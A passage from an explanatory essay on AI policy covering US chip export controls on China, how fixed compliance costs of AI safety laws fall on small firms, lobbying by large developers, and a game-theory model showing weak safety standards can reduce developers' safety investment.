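Miller considers the rule an overdue fix for a loophole and expects Chinese developers to fall further behind. ChinaTalk's model supports that expectation if the government enforces the rule. By the end of 2028, China's most advanced training capacity would be delayed by a little over a month for every 10 percent of its rented compute that the rule stops. The six-month delay in the article's title would require the rule to stop about half of that compute.

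Restricting chip sales to China may leave more chips for American companies. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found that chip factories and memory suppliers were fully booked, so production for China displaces production for American customers. It calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which have 1.7 times the total processing power of those H200s. Demand from Southeast Asian data centres is mostly for the newer chips, so each chip made for them would displace closer to one chip for American customers.

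Korea JoongAng Daily presents the opposite view, that the rule could backfire by strengthening Huawei. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has thanked Trump and called overtaking the United States a "matter of time". But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and DeepSeek and other buyers are waiting more than a year for its latest chips, so new customers will add little to its output soon. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Lin that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

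The loss of leverage is a more immediate drawback. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left cloud access open so that it could watch Chinese companies, keep their business and still be able to threaten to cut them off later. Miller acknowledges the argument about leverage but says the Trump administration did little to develop it.

A threat to cut off customers gives the most leverage while they still depend on the service. Washington carried out much of its threat without asking Beijing for anything in return, so it has delayed Chinese AI training but won no concessions. It can still offer export licences, but they will give it less leverage as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips.

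### What Washington can no longer see

When chips are traded secretly, a government loses count of them as well as control over them. The ranges in ChinaTalk's April estimate give some idea of how uncertain the count becomes.

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
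| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 7.0 |

Public companies report their sales, and an export licence can name the buyer and set conditions on how it uses the chips, but smuggled chips leave no such record. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes Chinese planning and tender documents that openly specify restricted Nvidia chips. One project in Gansu province was to hold about 3,072 of them, but the documents do not show whether any arrived. American officials who cannot tell planned chips from working ones may misjudge China's strength and the success of their policy.

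Renting is easier to observe in principle, because the operator knows who is paying. But the US government had made little use of that advantage. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. The November rule could give the government more information by requiring checks on customers and their owners. But if Commerce refuses most licences and the customers turn to smuggled chips at home, the department will know less about them than before.

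### Rare earths and American concessions

China can also retaliate by withholding materials that American industry needs. Smuggling and renting make a control less effective, while retaliation can persuade the US government to withdraw it.

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China retaliated by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, most of which it refines for the world, and for magnets containing them. Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted the restriction in early July after the two governments agreed to resume trade. Later that month it again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said was part of the agreement on magnets. The United States thus relaxed chip controls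 partly to regain access to magnets that China had restricted in response to tariffs.

The next round involved export controls more directly. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. China had probably been preparing such detailed rules before the American announcement. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October measures and the United States suspended its ownership rule, each for a year. The United States also halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

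Retaliation cancelled the ownership rule's entire effect for that year, after the rule had been in force for only six weeks. The tariff cut was a side effect, because it did not give China any chips. The H20 ban also ended with a return to the earlier policy. Retaliation would make a new control backfire if it also led Washington to loosen older controls or give up stronger ones that it would otherwise have adopted. This is plausible, but outsiders can rarely tell which controls officials abandoned for fear of retaliation.

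China's threat may also weaken with use, because restrictions encourage new supply elsewhere, as its 2010 quotas did. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and magnet factories take years to build, so China keeps much of its leverage in the meantime.

China has since proposed controls on AI itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and does not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable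 and that one aim of the list was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft came a month before the American rule on rented chips, so it cannot have been a response to that rule. It also does not replace any of the computing power that China has lost. But it does cover deploying restricted models overseas, so a Chinese developer might need Beijing's permission to run one in a Malaysian data centre. In that case the Chinese controls would reinforce the American ones.

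## How the fixed costs of safety rules favour large developers

Safety rules can change who develops AI as well as how carefully they do it. A company spends roughly the same amount on documenting a product, testing it and answering a regulator's questions whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. This fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue:

share of revenue = F ÷ R

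If a rule has a fixed cost of $2 million a year, a start-up with yearly revenue of $10 million spends 20 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.02 percent. Few start-ups have a profit margin of 20 percent, so the rule could push a healthy start-up into losses or deter people from founding one. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses the same $2 million figure to argue that regulation protects established companies from competition.

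If a rule is meant only to make AI safer, weaker competition is an unwanted side effect. It counts as a backfire if the government also wanted to restrain dominant companies, or if the companies that survive are less safe than the ones that left the market.

Compliance costs matter much less to companies that train frontier models, because they already spend far more on compute. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ of the operations commonly used in training each second, but in practice it reaches perhaps 40 percent of that. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Compliance at $2 million would add 1.4 percent. If the final run uses only a fifth of a project's computing power, as Cunningham estimates, the whole project costs about $700 million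 and compliance adds 0.3 percent. Even if compliance cost $20 million, it would add only 3 percent. Anyone who can raise $700 million can probably raise another $20 million, so at the frontier the cost of compute keeps out far more newcomers than the cost of compliance does.

Most AI start-ups build applications, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than training frontier models. They often build on a larger company's model. A good application may cost a few hundred thousand dollars to develop, so a fixed cost of $2 million for complying with safety rules could determine whether its maker goes ahead.

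### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

No AI safety law has been in force long enough for economists to measure its effect on competition. The closest precedent whose effects have been measured is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It covers companies of almost any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and it allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

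The most widely quoted result comes from Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 to see which outside suppliers each one used for advertising, measuring its audience and other services. A week after the law took effect, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 suppliers. Concentration among suppliers had risen 17 percent, by a standard measure called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

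HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each *s* is one supplier's percentage share of all the links between websites and suppliers. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose from 146 to 171, so the market remained very fragmented, and the combined share of the two largest suppliers went from 9.8 to 10.5 percent. Advertising changed more. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of them, 98.9 percent kept Google.

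By the end of 2018, overall concentration was back where it had started, although in advertising it was still 6.3 percent higher. R Street cites the 17 percent increase but leaves out the recovery. The recovery doesn't prove that the law had become harmless to competition, because regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw nobody was enforcing the rules. Johnson and colleagues also had no good comparison group for the later months, and the market had been growing for years.

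Fixed costs probably explain little of the initial jump. Three-quarters of the cuts came within about two days of the deadline, too quickly for compliance costs to have driven small suppliers out of business. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, and they kept those they thought were better or legally safer. Similarly, a hospital worried about an AI law may prefer a famous supplier to an unknown one, even if the unknown one has paid for the same tests.

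*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) is the usual source on how the GDPR affected newcomers. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as sharply, so people would have wanted some of the missing apps. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

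A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical standards for apps, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps began to fall almost two months before the GDPR applied, including a drop of 116,654 in a single day. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop, although the GDPR applied there too. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, but it had lost nearly as many before.

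Given the Oxford critique, the one-third figure is an unreliable estimate of the law's effect. The study's survey of 650 German app developers is better evidence that the law had some effect, because Google's purge cannot explain their answers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed. Both figures leave out developers who had quit altogether before the survey.

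In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the GDPR raised the cost of using data for firms of different sizes. They used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider and a difference-in-differences comparison of European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than if they had followed the American trend. From changes like these, Demirer and colleagues inferred that the law had raised the cost of using data by 22.4 percent on average, by 28.6 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and by about 14 percent for the largest fifth.

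R Street reports that researchers at MIT found the GDPR worked "like a 25 percent tax on smaller companies". If this refers to the study by Demirer and colleagues, two of whom are at MIT, the comparison greatly exaggerates the burden, because data is a small part of a company's costs. For software firms, the law raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3 percent. These make up about 11.8 percent of a typical software firm's costs, so its total costs rose by about 0.6 percent. In manufacturing, the increase was less than 0.1 percent.

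These figures cover only variable costs, which grow with the amount of data a firm holds. They leave out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, so the total burden on small firms was more than 0.6 percent. The study shows that large firms can have an advantage even in variable costs, perhaps because their specialists handle each request more cheaply.

The GDPR is a better guide to rules for AI applications than to rules for frontier models. It covered millions of businesses, most of them small, while the frontier laws in California and New York cover only a handful of developers. It also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps and websites sold or used to target advertisements, so it reduced their revenue and raised their costs. A duty to test a model and publish a safety plan doesn't take away a source of income in the same way.

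### What the EU AI Act was expected to cost

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most of the cost figures in public debate come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. It assumed a typical AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. It estimated that meeting the proposed requirements on training data, records, information for users, human oversight and robustness would cost €29,277, or 17 percent of that. Developers would do some of this work without a law and would get better at it over time, so the study reduced its estimate for 2025 by about 36 percent, to roughly €18,700.

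A company might also have to set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures and checks for everything from design to complaints. The study estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. It also estimated that compliance would cost the global AI industry a total of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025, assuming 10 percent of AI products were high-risk.

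Critics derived much larger numbers from this study. Benjamin Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* presented calculations by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the center had probably multiplied all AI investment by 17 percent. That treats every AI system as high-risk and assumes that no developer already does any of the required work. By a rough calculation, correcting both errors reduces the five-year estimate from €31 billion to about €2 billion.

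| Claim | How it seems to have arisen | What the 2021 study estimated |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act will cost the EU €31 billion over five years | 17% of all AI investment | The 17% applies only to high-risk products whose developers start from nothing |
| Compliance takes 17% of AI investment | €29,277 ÷ €170,000 | 17% of the cost of developing one such product |
| A small firm will pay up to €400,000 for one product | €330,000 + €71,400 | The high estimate for setting up a new quality system and maintaining it for a year |

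Such figures have stayed in circulation. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* made the second claim in its headline, and The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeated the first long after CEPS had corrected it. According to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the act could cost companies about €3.3 billion a year. That matches the top of the 2021 study's range, which was for the whole world, though this could be a coincidence.

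The corrected figures can still be high for a small firm. A start-up with one high-risk product and no quality system might spend €193,000 or more on setting one up, more than the €170,000 it spent developing the product. The high estimate of €330,000 would be a third of revenue for a firm with revenue of €1 million, but only 0.03% for one with revenue of €1 billion. A larger company can also spread the cost over many products, and a medical device maker may already have a quality system. The study left out the cost of legal advice and consultants, which a small firm without its own lawyers is more likely to need.

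Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes in *AI Act* that the Commission expected the law to leave most small and medium-sized businesses unaffected, because they don't make high-risk systems. The costs fall heavily on the minority that do make them.

Nobody has yet measured what it costs to comply with the high-risk duties, because they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A survey for ACT | The App Association, a lobby group for small developers, found that 58 percent of small AI developers in the EU and Britain blamed regulation for delaying a launch, but so did 44 percent of those in the United States, which has far fewer such rules. The group's estimate that European firms each lose €94,000 to €322,000 a year is calculated from assumptions, such as that half of the savings firms make from AI depend on the AI models that reach them late.

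### Exemptions and the thresholds they create

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies or giving them lighter duties. The main laws on frontier models do this in different ways.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations | No threshold | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect it from theft |
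| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year for the full duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, summarise risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, in force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |

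Both American laws limit how unequal the burden can be by applying their full duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A fixed cost of $2 million is at most 0.4 percent of such a company's revenue. A start-up that would lose a fifth of its revenue to the same cost is exempt from those duties. In California, though, a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold still has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model.

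The European threshold could affect smaller developers. By the same calculation as before, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, so $2 million of compliance would add 14 percent. That might be a noticeable expense for a university spin-off or a new company.

The EU has made its rules for high-risk AI applications lighter without exempting small firms from them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to December 2027 for many uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original act already offered concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (those with fewer than 250 employees under EU law), and the amendment extends several of them to "small mid-caps". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines these companies by reference to an earlier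 recommendation, with a limit of 750 employees. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these companies can use simplified technical documents, which the bodies that certify products must accept.

ACT | The App Association's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) welcomes the amendment for addressing several complaints from the association's members, but the underlying duties are unchanged. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, warns companies that risk management and documentation will still take considerable time to build. This compromise is defensible because a biased hiring tool harms applicants just as much when a ten-person company made it.

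Any exemption based on size gives companies a reason to stay small. In France, a company that hires its fiftieth employee has to set up a works council and meet many other obligations, and far more companies report 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that these rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Productive firms stay too small, so people they would have hired work at less productive ones or not at all. They put the resulting loss at 3.4 percent of French GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

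Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, looked at patents in the same setting. Companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate, and their innovation responded less than other firms' when demand for their products grew. The study's model implies that the rules reduced French innovation by 5.4 percent. Almost all of the loss was in minor improvements, presumably because only a breakthrough is worth crossing the threshold for. Research by Askenazy and co-authors suggests that some of the crowding at 49 employees may be false reporting, in which case the rules limit companies' actual growth less than the crowding implies.

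The EU's new category of small mid-caps is partly a response to this problem. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*, which covers a related set of laws, says the aim is to avoid a "cliff-edge" where obligations rise sharply. Under the AI Act, a company can now grow from 249 to 749 employees without losing the concessions. There is still a threshold at 750, but far fewer companies reach that size.

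In frontier AI, a revenue threshold probably distorts growth very little. A company with revenue of $500 million and a profit margin of 20 percent needs another $10 million in sales to recover a compliance cost of $2 million. If its revenue is doubling every year, that takes about ten days. French companies near the regulatory threshold of 50 employees grow much more slowly and can stay at 49 for years.

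Compute thresholds are easier to avoid, because a developer decides in advance how large a training run will be. It could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside both American laws with a model almost as good as one just above the threshold. No one has documented a developer doing this, and a company competing for the lead would give up a lot by capping its training.

Capable models can also fall below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid it. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

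6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3 a few weeks later, and R1 came close to the best publicly available American reasoning model on several tests. Meituan's much newer LongCat 2.0, at about 10²⁵ operations, is also far below the American thresholds. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold exempts more and more capable models.

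California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The newer laws allow some adjustment. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, and California's technology department must recommend annual updates to the state's definitions. Lowering the thresholds would cover more dangerous models but also bring back the fixed-cost problem, since companies that train good models cheaply have the least money for compliance. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at $5.6 million, and $2 million of compliance would have added more than a third to it.

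### Large developers on both sides

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. Large AI developers have an opportunity to profit this way, because a rule that costs them money can also weaken their competitors. A company with revenue of $10 billion would come out ahead from a rule that cost it $2 million if weaker competition raised its yearly profit by more than 0.02 percent of revenue.

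R Street points to OpenAI's leaders recommending licences for AI in testimony to Congress in 2023. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety rules. A licence can be a much greater obstacle than a reporting duty, because a newcomer cannot operate without one. But in *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month as the testimony, OpenAI said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. That exemption would have protected most start-ups, but not those trying to catch up with OpenAI.

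OpenAI also worked to weaken rules that would have applied to it. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that the company had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test the most expensive models for catastrophic risks and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million that has campaigned against state AI laws and against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act.

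Anthropic has more often supported regulation. After asking for changes to SB 1047, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

If safety rules mainly protected large developers, more of them would probably support the rules. Their opposition makes sense because some costs of the rules grow with the company. Suppose a company expects its next model to add 12 percent to its $10 billion in annual sales. A rule that delays the release by a month would cost it $100 million in sales, 50 times the $2 million in fixed costs. Large companies also have more to lose in fines and lawsuits.

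Anthropic's support for SB 53 is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out start-ups, because the law exempts them from its main duties. The law could still help Anthropic compete with other large developers. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little new work from it and more from any competitor that had been doing less. This gives Anthropic a commercial motive to support the law, but in this case the motive favours better safety practices.

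Small companies' interests can also be hard to separate from those of larger ones. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that ACT, which speaks for small developers in the debate over the AI Act, got more than half of its funding from Apple. Apple has its own disputes with EU regulators, and ACT's survey report includes complaints that Apple's features reach Europe late.

R Street's other main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States adopted in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis and make large banks less dangerous. If the act strengthened their market position, that would be much closer to a backfire than to a side effect. R Street notes that the number of community banks fell by 30 percent between 2012 and 2019. But American banks had been merging and closing since the 1980s, and R Street doesn't estimate how many would have disappeared without the act. It also complains that the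 act imposed similar stress tests on small and giant banks, but the act required them only of banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

### Whether regulation has concentrated AI

So far, the market for AI models has become more crowded. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in a 2026 policy brief that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period.

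The OECD also counts the developers that offer the best performance available at some price. There were two three years ago and eight in 2026, including large technology companies and newer specialists. A developer typically keeps such a position for only a few months. This competition doesn't necessarily make AI cheaper to use, because AI agents use many more tokens for each task. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation has already closed the market.

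These figures are a weaker guide to the future effects of regulation, because few binding safety rules were in force for much of the period. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so most of the new developers made their plans before either applied. More might have entered without the prospect of regulation, but the OECD doesn't estimate how many.

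The OECD attributes the concentration it does find mainly to the cost and scarcity of what developers need. Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend $660 billion in 2026. If each of them had to pay $20 million a year to comply with safety rules, the total would be $100 million, or about 0.015 percent of the 2026 figure. The OECD warns that dominant companies could lobby to influence regulation in their favour, but its main recommendations for keeping the market open concern access to computing power, data and skills.

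## How a weak safety standard can make products less safe

Safety rules can also shift work between companies that make a product together. For example, a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually adapts a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude for clinics. Both the model's developer and the software company can make the product safer. If the law requires only the software company to do this, the developer may do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to show that the developer can cut back its safety work by more than the software company adds, which leaves the product less safe than it would be with no standard.

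### Two companies and one product

In their model a general developer moves first and brings the technology from zero to a safety level *b₀*. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to *b₁*, which cannot be lower than *b₀*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* × *b₁*, where *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety. The developer receives a share *δ* of that revenue, between 0 and 1, and the specialist receives the rest. Their profits are

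developer's profit = δ × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

The numbers *c₀* and *c₁* measure how expensive safety work is for each company. Costs are quadratic, so doubling safety work quadruples its cost. The regulator can set a minimum for *b₀*, for *b₁* or for both. If either company would lose money under the rules, it drops out and neither company earns anything.

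Take the simplest case, in which *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the companies always split revenue equally. The specialist gains 0.5 from each unit of safety it adds, while the next unit costs it 2 × (b₁ − b₀). The two are equal once it has added 0.25, and it adds that amount whatever level it starts from. The developer can therefore expect all of its own work to show up in the final product, and the same calculation leads it to invest 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns

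0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875

### A minimum for the specialist alone

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49. It already does, so nothing would change if both companies carried on as before. But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 from any starting point. By investing nothing, the developer gives up only 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist has to do all the work itself and earns

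0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.0049

It just stays in business, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The specialist nearly doubles its safety work, from 0.25 to 0.49, but the developer withdraws 0.25. Because the product already met the standard, the standard did not directly raise safety, so even this small net drop makes it backfire.

Some other minimums lower safety more. A developer that invests nothing earns half of whatever minimum the specialist has to meet. If the minimum is above 0.375, that is more than the 0.1875 the developer earns by carrying on as before. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore lowers safety to the minimum itself, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by nearly a quarter. A minimum of 0.375 or below gives the developer no reason to change, and one above 0.50 raises safety as long as both companies stay in the market.

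The table applies the same formulas to several rules.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Developer's level, b₀ | Final safety, b₁ | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
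| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The specialist loses most under a weak rule that applies only to it, while the developer's profit can rise by almost a third. Large developers may therefore have a financial reason to prefer rules for the companies that use their models.

### Why the result is general

Laufer and colleagues proved that when costs are quadratic, some minimum safety standard will always make the product less safe if it applies only to the specialist. This minimum is below the safety level the product would have reached anyway. The result holds however the companies share revenue, as long as each gets some.

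A weak standard can make products less safe because it lets the developer save a lot by cutting its investment while losing very little revenue. Suppose the minimum is just below the unregulated level. If the developer cuts its investment, the specialist has to make up almost all of the difference, so the developer's revenue hardly falls. Its costs, however, fall by a definite amount, so the saving always exceeds the lost revenue if the minimum is close enough to the unregulated level. If investing nothing would make the specialist give up, the developer invests just enough to keep the specialist in the market, because otherwise it would lose everything.

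The possible loss of safety depends on the developer's share of revenue. In the example, a weak minimum could lower safety by at most 10 percent if the developer received 20 percent of revenue, but the loss could approach 40 percent if it received 80 percent, because the developer would have been doing most of the safety work.

The rule can still backfire if the companies renegotiate the revenue split once they learn of it. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit under a minimum of 0.49, the developer takes about 88 percent of revenue and invests 0.245, and the product still ends up at 0.49. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares and found backfire under each of three standard theories of bargaining. They also let the companies invest in both performance and safety. The theorem still holds if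 both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation, which requires that improving one doesn't make improving the other too much more expensive.

### Minimums for both companies

A regulator can prevent the backfire by stopping the developer from cutting its investment. In the example, a minimum of 0.25 for the developer is enough, even though the developer was already investing at least that much. A much lower minimum may not be enough. With minimums of 0.10 for the developer and 0.49 for the specialist, the developer would still gain by cutting its investment to 0.10.

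Higher minimums for both companies can benefit everyone. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. The companies wouldn't choose these levels without a law, because if the developer voluntarily invested 0.50, the specialist would make more money by adding its usual 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 needed to reach 1. The specialist would earn 0.3125, and the developer would be left with 0.125, less than it started with. The developer expects this and doesn't make the investment. The rule works as a *commitment device*, meaning that each company can profitably invest more because the other is required to do so too. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in the one-quality version of the model, small increases in both companies' levels can always raise safety and both companies' profits.

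A strict rule for the specialist alone could also raise safety to 1. The developer would then do just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out, and would take all the profit. In practice, a specialist that only breaks even might well leave the market.

### How far to trust the model

This is a theoretical result, and no field evidence yet shows a developer reducing its safety work because of a rule for its customers. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, in its final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes its numbers as illustrations, not measurements of current regulation. The theorem establishes that a harmful minimum standard exists, but not that regulators are likely to choose it.

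Treating safety as one number assumes that either company's work can replace the other's, which is often unrealistic. Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that a medical software company cannot easily find flaws inherited from the general model, while the model's developer cannot anticipate every clinical use. If the specialist can't meet the standard without a sound general model, the developer has to keep investing in safety or lose the business. But if the standard tests only what the specialist can fix, a product could pass while its hidden flaws got worse. The analysis also assumes that the specialist never undoes the developer's work, although adapting a model can weaken its safeguards.

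Full compliance is another simplifying assumption, and without it the product can be even less safe. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the specialist will ignore the minimum of 0.49. The developer would then invest 0.125 instead of nothing. The product's safety would be 0.49 if the specialist complied and 0.375 if it didn't, for an average of about 0.43, which is lower than with full compliance or with no rule.

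When a developer serves several specialists, a rule for one can affect the others. In an example with healthcare, law and finance, Laufer and colleagues found that a single weak minimum for all three specialists lowered safety in every field. But rules often cover only some uses. Suppose the developer in the worked example serves two identical specialists with the same model. Without regulation, it would invest 0.50 and both products would reach a safety of 0.75. If one of them is subject to a minimum of 0.70, the developer cuts its investment to 0.25. The regulated product falls to 0.70 and the unregulated one to 0.50, so the customers the rule doesn't protect lose more. With ten specialists, one of them regulated, safety would fall by at most about 5 percent for the regulated product and 9 percent for the others, because the developer would still have reason to invest for the other nine.

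Competition between developers could prevent the backfire. In the original example, a rival developer that kept investing 0.25 would still earn 0.1875, and the specialist would earn far more by switching to the rival's model. Dozens of companies now develop language models, so many specialists can switch, though they may have to repeat tests and rewrite software.

The developer in the model also has no reputation of its own to protect and pays no compensation for accidents. But large developers sell chatbots directly to the public, and a scandal in a hospital could lose them customers elsewhere. In the example, the developer gains 0.0575 by cutting back on safety when the minimum is 0.49. If doing so cost it more than that in lost sales or legal claims, it would keep its old safety level.

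Minimum safety standards do not backfire in a later model, from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). In the model, one developer supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The companies bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the developer can reduce accidents by collecting more training data. Tsoy proved that requiring a minimum safety investment from either the developer or the companies never lowers total safety investment in this setting.

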